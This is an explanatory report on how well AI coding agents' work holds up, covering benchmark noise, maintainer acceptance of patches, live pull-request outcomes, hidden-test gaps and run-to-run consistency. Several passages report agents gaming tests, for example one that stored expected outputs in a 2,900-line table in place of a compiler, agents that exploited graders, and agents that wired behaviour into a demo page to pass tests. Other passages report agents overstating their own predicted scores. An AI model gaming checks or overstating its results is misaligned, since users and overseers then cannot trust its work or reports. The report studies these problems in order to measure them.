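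| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch faster in all 12 runs | Reference patch met the original rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Passing all 12 runs is a demanding standard because one bad result is enough to fail. For GSO and SWE-fficiency, the typical reference patch still cuts running time by more than half. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, which is that its typical reference patch changes running time by 0.03%, while repeated measurements of the same patch typically vary by 1.4 percentage points. An agent compared with such a patch could win or lose by chance.

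Even with reliable timings, the scoring rule can decide who comes first. GSO counts the tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference patch. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference patch's speed-up to get a ratio *r*ᵢ for each task, and then combines the ratios with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}$$

A single very low ratio lowers this kind of average sharply. An agent that matched the reference patch on 497 tasks and got the minimum ratio on one would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33, instead of 1. A failed patch counts as no change to the code, so a failure lowers the score most on tasks where the human made the program hundreds of times faster.

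Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total in the denominator, depending on the submission. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for a third. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs in a different order. GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. When the team raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5 to limit the effect of any one bad task, six of the eight submissions changed rank on SWE-fficiency, and Opus 4.5 fell from first to third.

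The agents' work was better than these unstable rankings might suggest. The team took the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had held up and looked at the best of ten public submissions for each. At least one agent wrote a correct patch that made the code faster on 449 of the tasks, and at least one matched or beat the human's speed-up on 384. No single agent did that well, and someone using one agent wouldn't have the other nine attempts to choose from.

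## Would maintainers accept the code that passes?

Tests check what code does when it runs. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids unnecessary changes. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

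### METR's review

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether good patches were failing the tests. The failed patches covered 27 issues, and a maintainer would have accepted one on only one of those issues, so METR counted every failed patch as unacceptable.

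The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being acceptable. METR mixed the models' patches with 47 randomly chosen original human fixes, all of which the projects had originally accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a model or a person had written each patch.

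The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. Reviewers differ in taste, and they are not perfectly consistent, so even a good patch has a fair chance of rejection. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests.

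On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, the two differences imply these averages:

| Outcome, averaged over the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 57.6% |
| Maintainer accepts the patch, raw | 22.7% |
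| Maintainer accepts the patch, adjusted | 33.4% |

After adjustment, then, maintainers would accept about 58% of the patches that pass and reject about 42%, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones they accept, and any of those would make the true gap larger.

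Fussy reviewing doesn't explain the gap either. METR tried a lower standard, which accepted any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met a similar standard. The models' scores under the lower standard were still about half of their test scores.

### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the reported problem, it fixed the problem but broke other code, or it worked but was badly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are false passes, which better tests could catch. Poor quality is harder to test for, because badly written code can still behave correctly.

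The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing patches hadn't fixed the problem. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but its work was better, because it failed only on quality in many tasks that 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright. Sonnet 4.5's gains over Opus 4 were mostly in quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

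The acceptance rate doesn't show some improvements. If a model goes from writing broken patches to writing working but untidy ones, its test score rises but its acceptance rate hardly changes, even though the untidy patches are much more useful to a maintainer willing to clean them up.

### Is acceptance improving more slowly?

Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence, since the standard error is 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

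Even a real difference of this size wouldn't mean that quality was lagging. From the oldest model to the newest, the test score on these tasks rose from about 32% to 66%. Suppose maintainers had accepted 58% of passing patches throughout. Adjusted acceptance would then have risen from 18% to 38%, a gain of 20 points instead of 34, because it is a fixed fraction of the test score. Spread over the 15 months between the two models, that 14-point shortfall is slightly more than the difference METR measured.

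METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. These figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, commented that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, a model would need 8 to 16 months to get from 8 minutes to 50, but METR's data can't show whether the horizon based on maintainers' decisions is growing that fast.

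The study gave the models one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the code without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request. The issues were old, a reviewer might have recognised a human fix, and every model used the same harness. However, METR favoured the models by deleting their leftover debugging files and asking maintainers not to penalise missing tests, even though many projects require tests.

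The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

### Newer models

Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, so METR's figures don't measure the models of late 2026. The closest thing to an update is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. It describes a benchmark that estimates whether a maintainer would accept a patch, without a maintainer having to read each one. Developers from 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

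Some criteria are "blockers". The maintainer would refuse a patch that fails any of these, so it scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, and checks that the patch doesn't change unrelated files.

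One task is to write a single function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but sent the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same for now, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. This violates a blocking requirement, so the whole patch scores zero. In a live review, the maintainer could ask for the last few lines to be changed.

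In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

These scores probably understate the share of patches good enough to accept, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition's audits often found subtle faults in those accepted changes. Some human work that maintainers accepted would therefore probably fail. METR's 68% human baseline shows how much such a baseline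 can matter, so 45.5% can't be compared directly with METR's 33%.

### Pull requests in live projects

Maintainers also make real decisions about agents' work, and the agent can usually revise the work in those cases. Microsoft published figures for GitHub's Copilot coding agent on dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET programming platform. The agent opened 878 pull requests there between May 2025 and March 2026, each at the request of someone with maintainer rights. "Merged" means accepted into the project, and the success rate excludes pull requests that are still open.

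| Opened by | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Copilot agent | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |

The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% in the first month, when it opened only 24 pull requests, to about 71% in early 2026. Better models may have contributed, but the staff were also learning which tasks to assign and how to write instructions.

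Some pull requests were closed for reasons other than poor engineering. Copilot can open a pull request before it has written anything, and 56 of the closed ones contain no changes, sometimes because the developer had changed their mind and sometimes because someone had already fixed the issue. Without those 56, the success rate is 73.1%. Another pull request was meant to make .NET reject certain odd search patterns that it had always allowed. The agent did this cleanly, but the tests it had to alter showed that the old behaviour was deliberate, so the maintainer closed the pull request and dropped the idea. In other cases the agent was at fault. A change to some cryptographic code went through more than 20 rounds of edits before the maintainer gave up and concluded that the agent was poor at problems that need architectural judgement.

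Microsoft's account warns against reading the table as a contest between people and AI. Staff gave the agent small, well-defined tasks and kept the complicated ones, which should have raised its success rate. Most of the "human" work also involved AI, and the author informally estimates that only a minority of his colleagues' pull requests are now made without significant help from it. The table therefore compares developers who use AI as they see fit with an agent that does most of an assigned task by itself.

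### Why acceptance rates mislead

Larger collections of pull requests have the same problem and several others. The most widely used, AIDev, includes 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in popular projects up to July 2025. Projects merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging them and had not decided on the rest, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people among decided pull requests.

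That average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which opened 65% of the agents' pull requests. Projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51% for the other four agents together and 43.0% for Copilot alone. These rates may greatly overstate Codex's advantage over Copilot, because they count only the attempts that become pull requests. A developer who runs an agent privately can discard three bad attempts and submit the fourth, but if the agent opens its pull request at the start, its bad attempts are counted too.

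Many merges also involve no second opinion. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account opened and merged 77.5% of agents' accepted pull requests, compared with 57.6% of people's. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came within an hour. An hour is enough time to check a small change, but such a quick decision may also mean that the developer had decided before the pull request existed.

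Acceptance also depends on the type of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that projects merged 82.1% of agents' documentation changes and 66.1% of their new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that builds features. Acceptance varies even more between projects. For changes meant to make code faster, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 33% in projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. Some of the strict projects may be receiving worse work, but others don't want agents' pull requests. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (2026), software engineer ezyang describes popular projects so overwhelmed by poor AI pull requests that some now refuse all contributions from outsiders. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that the most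 common pattern among unmerged pull requests was little or no human attention before someone closed them.

A fairer design compares pull requests that the same developers made with and without AI in the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one such study, which found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the developers wrote themselves. This design removes differences between developers and between projects, but the tasks may still differ because the developers chose which ones to give to Claude.

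### What happens after the merge

A project may revert, or undo, a merged change that turns out to be a mistake. In dotnet/runtime, developers reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). There were too few reverts to tell whether the two rates differ.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found much higher revert rates in the AIDev projects. Within 90 days of merging, the rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents were close to the human rate. The human rate is about 14 times the one in Microsoft's data, probably in large part because the methods differ. Microsoft counted pull requests whose titles named the change they were reverting. Kraishan looked at later edits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and flagged any whose message resembled a revert. Some of those edits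 may have undone somebody else's work, which would make the rates too high for everyone. That shouldn't by itself favour Codex over Devin, but differences in the tasks people gave each agent might.

Reverts are rare, so researchers also track how soon later changes alter or delete each line of code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They used hazard ratios to compare how quickly developers changed agents' lines and people's lines in the same project. A ratio above 1 means they changed agents' lines faster. For changes of every kind, the ratio was 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference. For corrections, mostly bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). The absolute difference was small. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

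Whole pull requests show a similar pattern. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) report that, across 218 projects, agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days. Again, most changes needed no fix. *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives the fix rate for agents as 3.68%.

Studies disagree on whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 different ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every analysis. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method, and comparisons within projects showed no difference.

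Seemingly minor choices had large effects. In one version of the data, developers had changed 50.3% of human lines by the end of the study. When the researchers excluded tool-generated code and code copied from other projects, that figure fell to 30.1%, while the agents' figure stayed at about 23%. Sorting changes by purpose is just as sensitive to such choices. An early keyword search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commit messages.

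Rahman and colleagues re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and also found no overall difference. But their finding on whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they identified a correction. Xia and Miller's sorting method agreed closely with the labels one of them had given by hand to a sample of 100 changes, so their result isn't obviously an artifact of how they identified corrections. Xia and Miller's data is also more recent, since Rahman and colleagues' pull requests all date from before August 2025.

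Code can also survive because nobody looks at it, so survival doesn't prove quality. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more changes, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. Reviewers may be catching faults that would otherwise need fixing later, but projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too. The six project characteristics they examined, including the share of unreviewed merges, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

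## Does the work hold up on cases the agent could not see?

Tests and reviews of an agent's code cover the inputs someone thought of, but users will bring others. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents' engineering work does on cases the agents couldn't see. The difference, which they call the deployment gap, averaged 18 points on a 100-point scale. The team is at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers.

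### How OWE-Bench measures the gap

Domain experts wrote the benchmark's 26 tasks, which cover software, machine learning, scientific computing and physical engineering. An agent might speed up a database, train a small language model to solve chess puzzles, or design an electric aircraft. It gets a starting version, practice material and 4 to 18 hours. It can test and revise its work any number of times, but it can't see or query the cases that decide its score. Each of 14 models attempted every task eight times.

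The tasks have no pass mark. Each produces a raw result *r*, based on measures such as speed, cost or geometric accuracy, which Cole and colleagues convert to a score:

$$s = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

Here *b* is the starting version's result and *c* is an estimate of the best result possible with current technology. An agent that improves nothing scores 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%.

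Cole and colleagues also scored the finished work on the provided cases, using the same rule. The deployment gap is the provided-case score minus the hidden-case score. They could calculate it for 21 of the 26 tasks. On those, the average attempt scored about 43% on the provided cases and 26% on the hidden ones, and every model's score dropped.

### Where the gap comes from

Over-fitting is only one possible cause, because hidden cases can also be harder than the provided ones or different in kind. The gap depended heavily on how the two sets were related:

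| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 |

Two tasks in the last row had gaps of 67 and 70 points. In one, agents learn to detect faulty bearings from vibrations, and the hidden cases come from machines they have no data on. In the other, they fill in cloud-covered parts of satellite images, and the hidden images show new regions. A large drop is unsurprising in both tasks. The average gap over the other 19 tasks is about 12 points.

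The nine tasks in the top row give the best evidence of over-fitting, but two of them account for most of that row's gap. The average gap on the other seven is only about 2 points, and on one of those, the chess task, it was 0.1.

One of the two exceptions involves MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. The agent has to reduce the number of processor instructions MicroPython needs to run programs, without changing their output. The average gap was 25 points. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs instead of improving the core interpreter, which runs every program. It also measured speed only on the practice programs, so its measurements couldn't reveal the mistake.

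The other exception had a gap of 54 points. In this task, the agent turns a database's stream of changes into a shorter script with the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 tested its work extensively, but only on patterns that its rules already handled.

Software work also failed more abruptly than most other kinds of work. Of 896 software attempts, 134 (about one in seven) passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden workloads. The grader checks that the output is correct before it gives credit for speed, so one rare bug can reduce the whole score to zero. This is strict but realistic, since a fast database is rarely useful if it returns wrong answers.

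Deliberate cheating explains almost none of this. The team reviewed all 2,912 attempts and found 38 in which the agent tried to exploit the task or its grader. Only eight of those had earned any reward, and the team set their scores to zero.

### A model that fitted the examples

Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, at 35 points. The gaps for the other thirteen models ranged from 10 to 22 points. The drawing-to-CAD task illustrates the problem. The agent writes a program that turns engineering drawings without dimensions into editable 3D models of machined parts, and it gets example drawings with the correct parts to practise on.

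Argon's best program rebuilt example parts exactly, scoring 1.00. On a similar hidden flange, it made the outline too large, cut back the top edge, and scored 0.14. On a hidden bracket whose upright should lean, it produced a short, straight block and scored 0. Argon ranked first of the fourteen models on this task's example parts and seventh on the hidden ones.

If the benchmark had graded the provided cases, Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. Most of that rise comes from the three tasks that involve 3D models. Without them, Argon ranks seventh on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones, though the gap between its scores on the two sets is still the largest. Cole and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded some models for passing visible tests, but they have no evidence on how Google trained Argon.

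Argon's rise was unusual. Across the fourteen models, the rank correlation between provided and hidden scores was 0.96, so the order barely changed, much as image classifiers kept their order on new photographs. But a high correlation is easy to get when the models range from nearly useless to very strong, and it is less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. The three models just below Fable 5.2 scored within a point of each other on the hidden cases, and their order was different on the provided ones.

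### Agents can compare their versions but can't predict their scores

Provided cases are still useful for choosing between versions. Cole and colleagues took each model's eight attempts at a task and picked one in three ways:

| How to pick one of eight attempts | Average hidden score |
|---|---|
| At random | 25.8% |
| Best score on the provided cases | 32.2% |
| Best score on the hidden cases, in hindsight | 38.0% |

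Picking the attempt with the highest score on the provided cases gained 6.4 points of a possible 12.2, or about half. On software tasks it achieved only a third of the possible gain, because some attempts that looked excellent on the provided cases failed completely on the hidden workloads. Agents also chose well within a single attempt, submitting a version that was on average less than 2 points worse than the best one they had saved.

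Predicting the hidden score was much harder. After each attempt, the team gave the model its task instructions and a log of its work, and asked it to forecast that score. The forecasts were too high by 21 points on average, and all fourteen models were overoptimistic. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time. When a range missed, the true score was nearly always below it.

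The models predicted that they would score only 5.5 points lower on hidden cases than on the provided ones. Misjudging their scores on the provided cases doesn't explain why they underestimated the drop, because on the 14 tasks where they forecast those scores accurately, they predicted a drop of 7 points and the actual drop was 20.

An agent can be good at choosing the better of two versions but bad at forecasting its score on hidden cases, because a comparison needs less information. Suppose one version scores 70% on the provided cases and another scores 60%, and both lose 25 points on the hidden ones. The agent will pick the right version without knowing about the loss. To forecast the hidden score, it has to imagine cases it hasn't been given.

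These forecasts came after the work was finished, so they may differ from what the agent would have said when it submitted. But the estimates that agents made during the work, which the team found in 89% of the attempts, were no better. They were too high by 25 points.

### Why more checking didn't help

Agents already checked their work often. On the drawing task and a similar one that starts from 3D scans, 92% of the finished programs from six models compared the part they had built with the original drawing or scan. Argon's programs did so in 14 of 16 cases.

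Cole and colleagues measured the effect of these comparisons by disabling them in GPT-6.1 Sol's 16 programs. Scores fell by 47 points on the provided parts and by 26 on the hidden ones. The comparisons had therefore improved the work on both sets, but more on the parts the agent had practised on. Removing them narrowed the gap between the two scores but made the programs much worse, so a small gap isn't always a good sign.

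The team also tested whether agents would do better if told to be careful. They gave each of 192 finished submissions from two tasks to a new run of the same model, with one more hour to improve it. They did this twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to compare each change with the current version on the provided cases and keep the original unless a change was better. Agents resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs with the careful instruction and 3% with the neutral one. The average hidden score was the same under both instructions, to within about 2 points.

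In 92 of the runs, the agent's new version did worse on the hidden cases than the original. In 80 of those, its score on the provided cases had stayed level or risen, so the agent had no warning from that score that it was making things worse.

The experiment tested more checking on the same cases, but different cases might have helped. Cole and colleagues studied failed attempts at the seven tasks where the provided scores were least reliable for picking the best attempt. In five of the seven, the main failure was not testing the work on anything like the hidden cases. For example, Opus 5.5 never tested a table-storage system with a full-size first batch of a million rows. Telling the agent to invent unfamiliar cases would address that failure more directly, but the team didn't try this.

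Studies of ordinary coding tasks have found the same limit. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), programs that failed a visible test went back to the model for correction. All 55 programs written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every visible test, so none went back, but five failed hidden tests. Across the methods compared, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden tests.

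Revising code until it passes a test can also make the code fit that test too closely. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django. A user complained that Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data with single quotes, where JSON uses double quotes. One system wrote a patch, and another wrote a test with a single example taken from the user's report. The patch failed this test, so a model revised it until it passed. The revised patch converted the data to JSON and displayed an empty value if the conversion failed. Django's own hidden test includes data that JSON can't represent, which should be displayed in its original form, so the revised patch failed that test.

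With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first try, and 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Another 22 patches passed the generated test after revision, and 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. The revised patches were probably for harder bugs, so revision may not explain the whole difference. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may write better tests.

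### How far the OWE-Bench result applies

Mercor selected its tasks for difficulty, so the scores don't describe ordinary engineering. The team started with roughly 400 tasks that had passed automatic checks and accepted 26. They rejected a task if a leading agent's average score got two-thirds of the way from the starting version's score to the ceiling. This may have inflated the gap between results on the examples and on the hidden cases, as well as lowering the scores. When agents do well on the examples but badly on the hidden cases, their official score is low, so Mercor was more likely to keep such a task than one where their work held up.

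The deployment is also simulated, so no one flew the aircraft or used the databases. A real engineer could often ask the customer for more examples. Some hidden cases may be harder than the visible ones. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the gap between the agents' designs and the best known ones was about 11 points larger for the hidden buildings, but about half of that excess was related to the size of those buildings.

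Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. The company supplies expert-written tasks, so evidence that leading models still fail such tasks is good publicity for it. Mercor (2026) says that engineers from its marketplace helped create an earlier coding benchmark. The team has released the tasks and the agents' logs, so other researchers can check the findings.

### Over-fitting or lack of ability?

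Other comparisons from 2026 also found large gaps, but they differ on what a gap means. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 complete programs, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them as users would. One database passed all the visible tests, which checked separately that it could join tables, group rows and filter groups. It passed only 35% of the hidden tests because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

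Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was wider for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) rightly rejects that inference, because an honest attempt can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. SpecBench contains examples of both. The database fell short because it was poorly designed, while one agent that was supposed to build a C compiler instead stored the expected output of each visible test in a 2,900-line table. That agent scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

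That compiler also shows how choosing the version with the best visible score can go wrong. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent discarded it and submitted the table because the table had a higher visible score.

Showing the agent better tests is a simple way to tell whether it lacks ability or information. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on an SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once it knew what to check. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

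Even a large, respected test suite can leave out a whole kind of case. Claude Opus 4.6 built another C compiler, checking its work against a suite of over 900 test programs, all of them valid. On SpecBench, the compiler scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two.

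*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences between visible and hidden scores when coding agents built or improved other AI agents. In 11 of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on its two example cases at the end of development. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Over-fitting wasn't the only cause, because the hidden cases covered written requirements that the examples left out, and many of the agents crashed or ran out of time.

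Five of Wang and colleagues' tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On these tasks, the coding agents improved an existing agent by 13.1 points on the visible cases and by 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of that gap is expected, because the agents submitted their highest-scoring version and its score was partly luck. But the researchers also found code written for particular visible cases in 14 of the 25 attempts.

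More examples help up to a point. On two of the building tasks, going from no examples to two raised the score on hidden tests by about 30 points. Going from two to four added nothing on one task and lowered the score on the other, though with only three attempts at each setting, the drop could be chance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on one codebase and found that showing them the tests from earlier requests raised scores by 4 to 5 points. Those tests helped keep existing features from breaking and showed agents names that later work relied on.

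Evidence from machine-learning research is mixed. An agent may train hundreds of models and check each against the same validation data, which should invite over-fitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tries to explain why the gap still stays small in ordinary research. OWE-Bench's chess task fits that description. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes over-fitting as a serious obstacle and cites earlier experiments on a set of machine-learning competitions. In those experiments, choosing each final entry by its hidden test score would have raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain would be luck, as with any choice of the top scorer.

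### Passing every test without delivering the product

Hidden tests can miss a failure if they run the wrong part of the code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other developers could add to their applications. Their 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 6 of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see which failed, but it couldn't read their code.

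Without access to the tests, the agent built real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, it used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, it wrote at least part of the table's behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. In one run, the whole product was a single 1,758-line file with no library.

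Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, they switched off the library code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another, where the page actually used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The study covers one product and two models. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the library fully in use in four of its six runs with access to the tests, while GPT-5.5 did so only in the run where it never used the tests. The written task told both models to deliver reusable building blocks, not a demonstration, but none of the 222 tests checked for that.

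## How often does an agent succeed when it repeats a task?

An agent can also fail a task it has already solved, even when the task is unchanged. An average score can hide this almost completely. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on the same 32 coding scenarios. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of just 0.9. But the agent passed only 15 of the scenarios every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16.

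### Two agents that both score 80%

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a stricter counterpart to pass@k. Where pass@k needs only one success in *k* attempts, their pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

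The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded.

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from shop and airline customers, such as returning a water bottle or changing a flight. A language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final database with the one correct result. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% of them on all eight of eight attempts.

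Two hypothetical agents show how much the measures can differ. A steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| pass@8 | 80% | Almost 100% |

The erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.2⁸. The erratic agent is the better choice if someone can recognise a correct result, because it will solve nearly any task within a few attempts. The steady agent is better if the same request comes in every day and each result takes effect immediately. On eight different tasks picked at random, the two are equally likely to succeed, with a 17% chance each of completing all eight.

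### Repeated runs of real agents

Real coding agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent using the model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. A purely erratic agent with the same average would have had a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 10%. Most of Devstral-2's successes were therefore repeatable, but five attempts would typically include both successes and failures on about 27% of tasks. For the weaker DeepSWE-Preview, that figure was 37%.

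Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. But agents still vary at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word. Computers that process many requests at once can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change the word the model picks. One different word early on can lead the agent to take a different approach. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail when researchers repeated a run at temperature 0.

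Removing randomness can make an agent solve fewer tasks. In one harness, DeepSWE-Preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

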